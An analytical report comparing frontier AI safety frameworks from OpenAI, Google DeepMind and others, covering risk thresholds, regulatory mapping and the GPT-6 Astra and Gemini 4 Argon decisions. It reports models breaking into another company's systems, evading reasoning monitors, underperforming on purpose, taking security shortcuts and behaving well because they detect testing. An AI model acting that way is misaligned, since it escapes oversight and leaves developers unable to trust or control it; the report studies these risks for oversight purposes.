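ai.rud.is puts the August rating for automated research at "low" and describes it as unchanged, although METR's review gives February's conclusion as "very low". In either case, Anthropic was less confident than before, partly because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests. A test that every new model passes can't show how close the next one is to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so the company has to rely more on judging how fast its own research is moving.

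## OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks for severe risks. The Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy last revised in April 2025, tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The Frontier Governance Framework, which followed in May 2026, sets out how OpenAI complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It also covers harmful manipulation, loss of control, and radiological and nuclear weapons.

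In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the top level of its Preparedness Framework because of the model's hacking ability. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI released it two days later, after several weeks of partial pauses.

### How OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company handles smaller harms through other policies.

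OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it tests for before each major release, if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible, so someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm
- measurable, so tests can closely track the potential for harm
- severe, on the scale above
- net new, so nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to undo it

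These criteria exclude many risks. If AI put millions of people out of work over ten years, the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but governments would have time to respond, so the risk would probably fail the last criterion. A risk that nobody knows how to measure is also excluded, however severe it might be. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories" for some of the excluded risks.

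### High and Critical

Three categories met the criteria in 2025, and each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
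| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

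OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, because someone could steal the model or it could cause harm inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so the framework requires it to halt further development of any such model until it has.

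The only safeguard listed for the High level in self-improvement is stronger security against theft and intrusion, since OpenAI treats this level mainly as a warning that Critical may be coming. The Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up in progress, and OpenAI's example is a jump as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is lower, requiring a doubling of the rate of progress.

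To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests and, if the results are unclear, slower studies such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find ways to draw out more. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

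According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team behind this process. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Research categories

The research list has five entries:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in safety tests
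- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or planting flaws in the code that monitors the model
- nuclear and radiological threats

OpenAI promises to study these areas and develop tests for them, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds. The first four cover much of what regulators call loss of control. The 2023 version had a single tracked category for model autonomy. In 2025, OpenAI split up this category, kept self-improvement as a tracked category, and moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research list because it considered their threat models immature.

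These abilities can still lead to stricter safeguards. If a model is High in biology, cyber or self-improvement and also capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI has to report how it protects against the model itself causing harm. But a model that resisted shutdown would cross no threshold if it had no special skill in any tracked category. This is defensible as long as a model would need hacking skills to escape, since OpenAI tracks those, but less so if it could escape by deceiving an employee.

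OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats for a different reason. Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, so OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study the risk outside classified settings. The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about such weapons.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in the 2023 framework, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI removed it without moving it to the research list.

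OpenAI gave two main reasons for handling persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. It said that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and laws for showing where an image or video came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

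A sensible argument for relying on investigations is that investigators who watch accounts for coordinated activity can see a real campaign. An evaluator can measure whether a model's messages change volunteers' minds, but the effect of a real campaign depends on how many people see it, whether they trust the source, and what else they hear.

OpenAI's reasons for not tracking persuasion are less convincing. It does not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The obvious candidate is measurability, and the harm is also hard to count in deaths or dollars. But sandbagging and nuclear weapons also failed the criteria, and OpenAI put both on the research list, which exists for dangers of this kind. It could have put persuasion there too. The argument about society applies just as well to biology, where OpenAI promises to support better pandemic preparedness and still tracks the capability.

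The removal also leaves the framework without a rule for what OpenAI should do before release if a new model turns out to be far more persuasive than the last. Under the old framework, such a result could have delayed the release. The ban on political campaigning doesn't address this, and it works only if OpenAI catches the campaigner. The Preparedness Framework now covers persuasion only as a means to other harms, since long-range autonomy includes tricking people into helping with an attack. A year later, the EU Code brought the category back into OpenAI's policies, but without a threshold.

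### A framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of a fuller framework that goes to the EU's AI Office. When announcing it on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

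The document covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the EU Code's four specified risks. OpenAI took much of the wording from the Code and SB 53, with some changes.

| Part of OpenAI's text | Source of the wording | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material risks" from developing, storing, using or deploying a model | SB 53 | Adds "of severe harm" |
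| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident" | SB 53 | Leaves out serious injuries |
| Cyber offence: "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and lower barriers for malicious actors | EU Code | Very little |
| CBRN: "attacks or accidents", from designing a weapon to using it | EU Code | Very little |
| Harmful manipulation: "strategic distortion of human behavior" | EU Code | Leaves out beliefs and high-stakes decision-makers, and names influence operations and election interference |
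| Loss of control: inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | EU Code | Leaves out self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals |
| Loss of control: evading a developer or user, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | SB 53 | Leaves out cyberattacks, which have their own category |

Copying the law makes it easy for a regulator to check that no category is missing, but some of OpenAI's changes matter. A nerve gas attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 500 would be large enough to meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. A model that helped someone deceive a single central banker would fit the EU's definition of manipulation more easily than OpenAI's, which focuses on coordinated campaigns and public opinion.

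OpenAI's definitions use words such as "including", so they don't rule these cases out. The company also accepts that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk applies, and a shorter definition in a company document wouldn't reduce its legal duties. The changes are more likely to affect which scenarios its staff think to test.

### Old thresholds in new categories

OpenAI sets three risk tiers for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For cyber and CBRN, Tier 1 covers models that add little to public information or give limited technical help. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, mostly word for word.

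This explains why the CBRN category's definition covers all four kinds of weapon but its tiers don't clearly do so. Tier 2 covers known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 covers new threats comparable to the most dangerous biological agents, or the automated production of biological threats. A model could give excellent help with a radiological device without clearly reaching either tier. OpenAI repeats its argument about classified information and scarce materials, and says it will continue to research nuclear and radiological threats.

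The loss of control tiers are new. Each one combines general ability with the ability to hide.

| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow cases with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
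| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Hides well enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. They are more specific than the sabotage tier in METR's template, but it is unclear where to put a model that has only one of the two abilities, engineering skill or hiding from monitors. A model with mediocre engineering skill might be more dangerous than a highly skilled one if only the weaker model could hide from every monitor.

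OpenAI sets no tier for harmful manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not for this one. The EU Code requires such an estimate for each risk and lets a company replace tiers with another test only for risks outside the four it specifies. The public text therefore seems to fall short of the Code, although the fuller version for the AI Office may contain more.

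OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but doesn't say what level is acceptable. As an example of a safety margin, it says it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

### Two scales of harm

The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for damage. The gap is wider for money, which is how people usually measure the harm from cyberattacks. On this reading, an attack on a payment system that cost $20 billion would be 20 times the Frontier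 Governance Framework's threshold but a tenth of the Preparedness Framework's.

Both documents use nearly the same capability thresholds for biology and cyber. This is odd because small attacks generally take less skill, so a threshold strict enough to prevent attacks that kill 50 people should be lower than one meant only for attacks that kill thousands. For weapons, OpenAI's threshold is probably low enough to cover both sizes of attack. A novice who made a known chemical weapon with a model's help might well kill dozens of people rather than thousands, and OpenAI would already have treated that model as High.

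The size of the harm probably matters more for which risks OpenAI includes. OpenAI's scale, like Anthropic's policy, could leave out a small radiological attack that SB 53 covers.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI has moved from High to Critical in cyber, while biology has stayed at High.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber for the first time |
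| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cyber |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August 2026 | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical in cyber |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber, also Critical, to vetted customers |

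The biology decision was precautionary, like Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the threshold and that it was strengthening its safeguards, so the framework gave the company some time to prepare. Astra remained at High in biology and chemistry, according to Notebookcheck.

The August decision came faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests over "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) and arranged for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

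Some of the pauses were also a response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. This monitoring scans a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. It adds about 20% to the computation required for the work it covers.

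### The evidence about Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. That score alone could not show whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which is about unknown flaws. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

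Astra came closer to the threshold in expert-led tests. It found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the system.

The threshold calls for success against "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI gave detailed results for only one browser and one operating system, so it had to judge whether the ability would carry over to others. Later results with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, make that judgement look reasonable. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.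 They also used it to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI can release a model with a Critical rating, but it has to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, both from malicious users and from the model acting on its own.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added systems that check for them. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve.

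OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers had them first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. GPT-6 Cyber is available only through Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a much wider release for Astra itself, starting with a limited set of organisations, with all paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate security work.

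OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would act outside its instructions by giving it very hard hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems available as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried the shortcut in about half of the tests (56% in one OpenAI document, 48% in another), while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes alignment evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI.

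One of OpenAI's findings weakens this case. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it had to push the model to do this, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. But monitoring is supposed to be the second layer of defence if alignment fails, and an unaligned model might try to evade it without being asked.

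This finding is also relevant to the loss of control tiers, because Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection "reliably". Astra "sometimes" evaded monitors in sabotage tasks, which may fall short of that standard, but it seems to come closer when it underperforms on purpose. The safety overview gives Astra's Preparedness level for cyber but no loss of control tier.

The Critical cyber threshold that Astra met has the same wording as Tier 3, the highest tier in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The EU Code requires at least one tier above any that a model has reached, so OpenAI needs a Tier 4, at least in the version of the framework it gives the AI Office.

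### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

OpenAI left the Critical threshold unchanged and accepted the consequences of acting on it, which counts in the framework's favour. It could have avoided those consequences by stretching the meaning of "many" and keeping Astra at High. It is hard to know how much of the delay was due to the framework, since OpenAI would probably have paused some work after the July incident anyway.

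However, OpenAI only partly halted development. The framework calls for the company to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI continued some Astra training and tests under stricter controls while it was still specifying the safeguards.

Under the safety margin in the Frontier Governance Framework, the halt should have begun on 7 August, because OpenAI's example is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. OpenAI could reply that it did not know Astra was Critical until 1 September, and that it had specified the safeguards by then, but this fits only the letter of the rule and not the safety margin. The framework has no exception for safety work, though one would have made sense, since a complete halt might also have stopped the testing that OpenAI needed to design the safeguards.

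The timing of the safeguards is a bigger problem. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links to the April 2025 text as the version the company applied. OpenAI described the safeguards a Critical model needs in the same announcement in which it concluded that Astra's were sufficient. Nobody outside the company could therefore compare Astra's safeguards with a standard set in advance, and allowing that comparison is the main advantage of writing a framework before it is needed.

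### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across both training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. No new version appears to have come out by the end of November 2026, so the April 2025 text is still current. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, uses the same three tracked categories.

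OpenAI's practice has since moved ahead of its written framework. In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against both misuse and misalignment after release. These protections depend more on whether OpenAI can contain a model and see what it is doing than on whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

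On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman went further and called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with shared measures of capability to determine when it applies. Under the current framework, a model does not cross a threshold just because it becomes harder to monitor. Under a limit like the one they propose, the decline that OpenAI found in Astra could be grounds for holding back its successor.

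## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, covers four areas of risk in its framework: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and misaligned models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework for regulators, but Google appears to use this one for regulators as well. Of the three companies, only Google has a threshold for manipulation in its main framework.

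Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Google still used that version's types of threshold in its October report on its model Gemini 4 Argon.

### Critical levels, tracked levels and alert thresholds

A *critical capability level* is the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Google defines the threshold by these capabilities and attaches no probability to it.

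In version 3.1, Google introduced *tracked capability levels*, which are lower thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm. A model that reaches one goes through much the same process as a model at a critical level, scaled to the smaller risk. The main difference is that Google doesn't require a safety case, a documented and reviewable argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

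An *alert threshold* is set below a critical level to warn Google that a model is getting close to it. Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could reach a critical level between two assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critical level corresponds to solving 80% of a set of hacking problems, and that Google's models gain about 10 percentage points between assessments. An alert threshold of 70% would then warn Google about one assessment before a model reached the critical level.

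When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may be to change the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has reached it.

### The seven levels

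| Level | Type | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Critical | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| CBRN uplift | Tracked | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | None given |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Critical | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
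| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Critical | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, reasonably adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| AI research acceleration 1 | Critical | Has helped to speed up AI development, making progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research automation 1 | Critical | Can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | 4 |
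| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it significantly undermines human control | None given |

Cyber and harmful manipulation have no tracked level, though Google may add more tracked levels as its analysis of the threats develops. Google measures uplift in the three misuse domains against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's new model doesn't change the threshold.

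Google never defines "severe" or "significant" and, unlike SB 53 and OpenAI's frameworks, gives no figure for deaths or damage. This matters most for CBRN, where the tracked and critical levels differ mainly in this wording. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 60 people, a reader couldn't tell from the framework which level the model had reached.

The acceleration level is also unusual because Google can confirm that a model has reached it only after AI progress has sped up. Malicious users may work harder than Google's testers to elicit dangerous abilities from a model, so Google has to test for misuse conservatively. In AI research, Google doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does, so it treats its own rate of progress as evidence. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, but it comes late, so the alert threshold has to provide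 early warning.

Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use details of the setting the model runs in. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk that it is misaligned, including when employees use it for sensitive work such as building security systems.

Google treats misalignment as potentially severe only at the two AI research levels. A model that was excellent at hiding from its monitors but mediocre at AI research would therefore not need a safety case for misalignment. This is hard to justify if the model is also skilled at hacking, since it could do great damage without being able to improve AI systems. A model that reached the cyber level would need a safety case, but that case would address people misusing the model rather than misalignment.

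The security numbers refer to levels defined by RAND, except for 2+, which is Google's own. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for example through background checks and 24-hour incident response. Google accepts that governments might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that defenders could use AI too and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. For full automation of AI research, it recommends level 4 but stresses that the whole industry has to adopt it.

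### How the list changed

Google's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that future breakthroughs might bring risks beyond those of the models then available.

Version 2.0 came out in February 2025, the week before the French summit. It added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Google DeepMind (2025) said the first version had focused primarily on misuse. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described the concern as models that might one day trick people into giving up control.

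By September 2025, when Google published version 3.0, autonomy was no longer a separate domain. The framework's change log covers only the April 2026 changes, so it doesn't explain why. A model that can work alone for weeks now reaches a level only if it meets one of the other definitions, for example by speeding up AI research or evading oversight.

Version 3.0 added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said that the new level put into practice Google's research on how generative AI manipulates people. They also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, reasoning that such models might act without direction and that developers would probably build them into their own AI development.

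The misalignment levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) were exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and Google had no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research and added such a rule through the stealth level, which is probably its most important improvement.

Google's change log records the merger without giving a reason. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the blog frontierrisk by a member of GovAI's team, presumes that the two risks have similar causes and need similar safeguards. That fits the argument Flynn and colleagues made in September. Google did say that it added the tracked levels to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

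### From a test result to a release

Suppose Google trains a new Gemini model that is very good at hacking. Before the first external release, Google has to do a "critical capability assessment". Its testers give the model software tools and extra computing power, because outside users will do the same. In this example, the model reaches the critical level for cyber. If it had reached no critical or tracked level, Google would have deemed the risk acceptable and could have released it.

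Google then develops safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, checking users' identities and paying people who find ways round the protections. It tests these safeguards and assesses the risk that remains. It treats a small private release as less risky than a public one, and a history of attempted misuse as a reason for stronger protection. It also considers what other public models can do.

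Because the model is at a critical level, Google also has to write a safety case. Under the framework, "the appropriate governance function" then reviews the evidence and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it isn't, Google can't release the model externally. Google may have to revisit the decision if incidents show that the safeguards are weaker than it thought.

The model's weights need security at level 2+, with some exceptions. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies do for similar models.

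Google sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Two reviewers could apply that principle to the same safety case and reach different decisions.

When Google improves the model, it starts with a lighter check. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the original justification. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, provided the governance function accepts the residual risk, assuming the model may have reached a capability level.

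For CBRN, cyber and manipulation, Google requires these deployment safeguards only before external release. Its staff could use the hacking model, and continue to train it, without them. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address harm that comes from the model itself, as when OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

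Google's rules for AI research and stealth also require safeguards for high-risk internal uses. They could protect against a similar incident only if Google recognised in time that a model had reached one of those levels.

### Testing manipulation on people

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a March post by Google DeepMind (2026), describes an experiment for measuring manipulation. Researchers recruit participants, record their attitudes, and randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group has no contact with an AI model. The other two interact with a model that the researchers have steered, explicitly for one group and less explicitly for the other. Afterwards, the researchers measure participants' attitudes again, test whether their behaviour has changed, and debrief them.

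The experiment measures how well the manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity). A malicious user needs a model that manipulates effectively when told to, but a model that manipulates without clear instructions could also harm ordinary users.

The design suits the framework's definition because it measures both beliefs and behaviour, which the definition refers to. The first group also represents Google's baseline for misuse, a world without generative AI. As an invented example, if 10% of that group chose a bad investment and 16% of those who talked to the model did so, the model's uplift would be 6 percentage points.

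Inferring "expected harm at severe scale" from those 6 points is much harder, because a test on volunteers doesn't show how far a real campaign would spread. Researchers also can't ethically push volunteers into seriously harmful decisions, so the most important cases are the hardest to reproduce. The framework refers to "identified high stakes contexts" without listing them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Google tested the right ones.

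Even so, an imperfect experiment can show Google before release that a new model is far more manipulative than the last one. Google bases its testing of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations.

### What Google found in its Gemini models

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google could no longer rule out that the model was approaching the critical level.

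Google DeepMind published its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. The table combines the report's findings on AI research with the executive summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*.

| Domain | Google's finding for Gemini 4 Argon without safeguards |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Can't rule out that it is approaching the critical level for biological information |
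| Cyber | Can't rule out that it is approaching the critical level |
| Harmful manipulation | Not among the thresholds that the summary lists as ones Google can't rule out |
| AI research | No significant end-to-end acceleration; some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Can't rule out that it is approaching the tracked level |

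The word "approaching" makes these findings hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated models as having crossed a threshold when they couldn't rule out that the models had. Google's wording is weaker, since a model approaching a critical level may still be below it, and a safety case is required only when a model reaches that level. But Google added safeguards in response to Argon's capabilities, and its report includes tests of how well the cyber and CBRN safeguards resist attempts to break them.

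Google also restricted who could use the model. On 30 September 2026, it began releasing Argon to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Programme, with paying customers to follow, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported that these defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version "without cyber guardrails". Protection against misuse of that version depends mainly on how well Google vets its users and whether they keep their accounts secure.

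The stealth finding matters because Google relies on monitoring models' written reasoning. Google gives this monitoring as an example of a safeguard for risky internal uses and describes it as one of its most effective techniques. Mowshowitz writes that Argon can often defeat the monitoring when motivated to, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks. As models get better at stealth, the monitoring becomes less reliable. To preserve it, Google avoids training Argon directly against its monitors, since that could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

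Argon is also much better than its predecessors at recognising when someone is testing it, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes a piece of written reasoning in which the model rejected hijacking a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well for that reason might behave differently if it thought nobody was studying it.

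### Outside assessments

The frontierrisk reviewer considers version 3.1 a meaningful improvement. The tracked levels are good practice because Google has to manage risks before they become severe, and the new security level addresses growing concern about insiders. The reviewer also finds the assessment process easier to follow and tentatively welcomes the lack of a separate compliance framework. Using a single document avoids the kind of mismatch found between Anthropic's lists.

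The same reviewer calls the stealth level "notably vague", because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The single-paragraph governance section mentions escalation procedures but doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but doesn't commit to when it will do so or what information they will receive.

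The reviewer also suggested that Google publish reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic does. The Argon report partly does this. It assesses how far AI has automated research within Google DeepMind and the risk of losing control of its models, and it describes independent testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. But the framework doesn't commit Google to publishing such reports. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google only "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

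Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

Mowshowitz praises the length of the Argon report but finds it frustrating to use because it often gives scores without enough context to interpret them, and switches between older Gemini models for comparison so that Argon always comes out ahead. He notes that Google, like its competitors, increasingly runs a range of tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thinks this works at a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely at one that only wants to look safe. He thinks the three major laboratories' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but that none is willing to commit to anything.

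## Frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all cover cyberattacks and at least some CBRN weapons, but differ on other categories. Meta, xAI and Microsoft revised their frameworks in the first half of 2026, and each added at least one of the EU Code's four specified risks. Amazon's framework dates from February 2025 and has the fewest categories. The leading Chinese developers have not published their own limits, although a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai helped write a framework they could use.

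### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026 replaced a version from February 2025 that covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The new version also covers loss of control.

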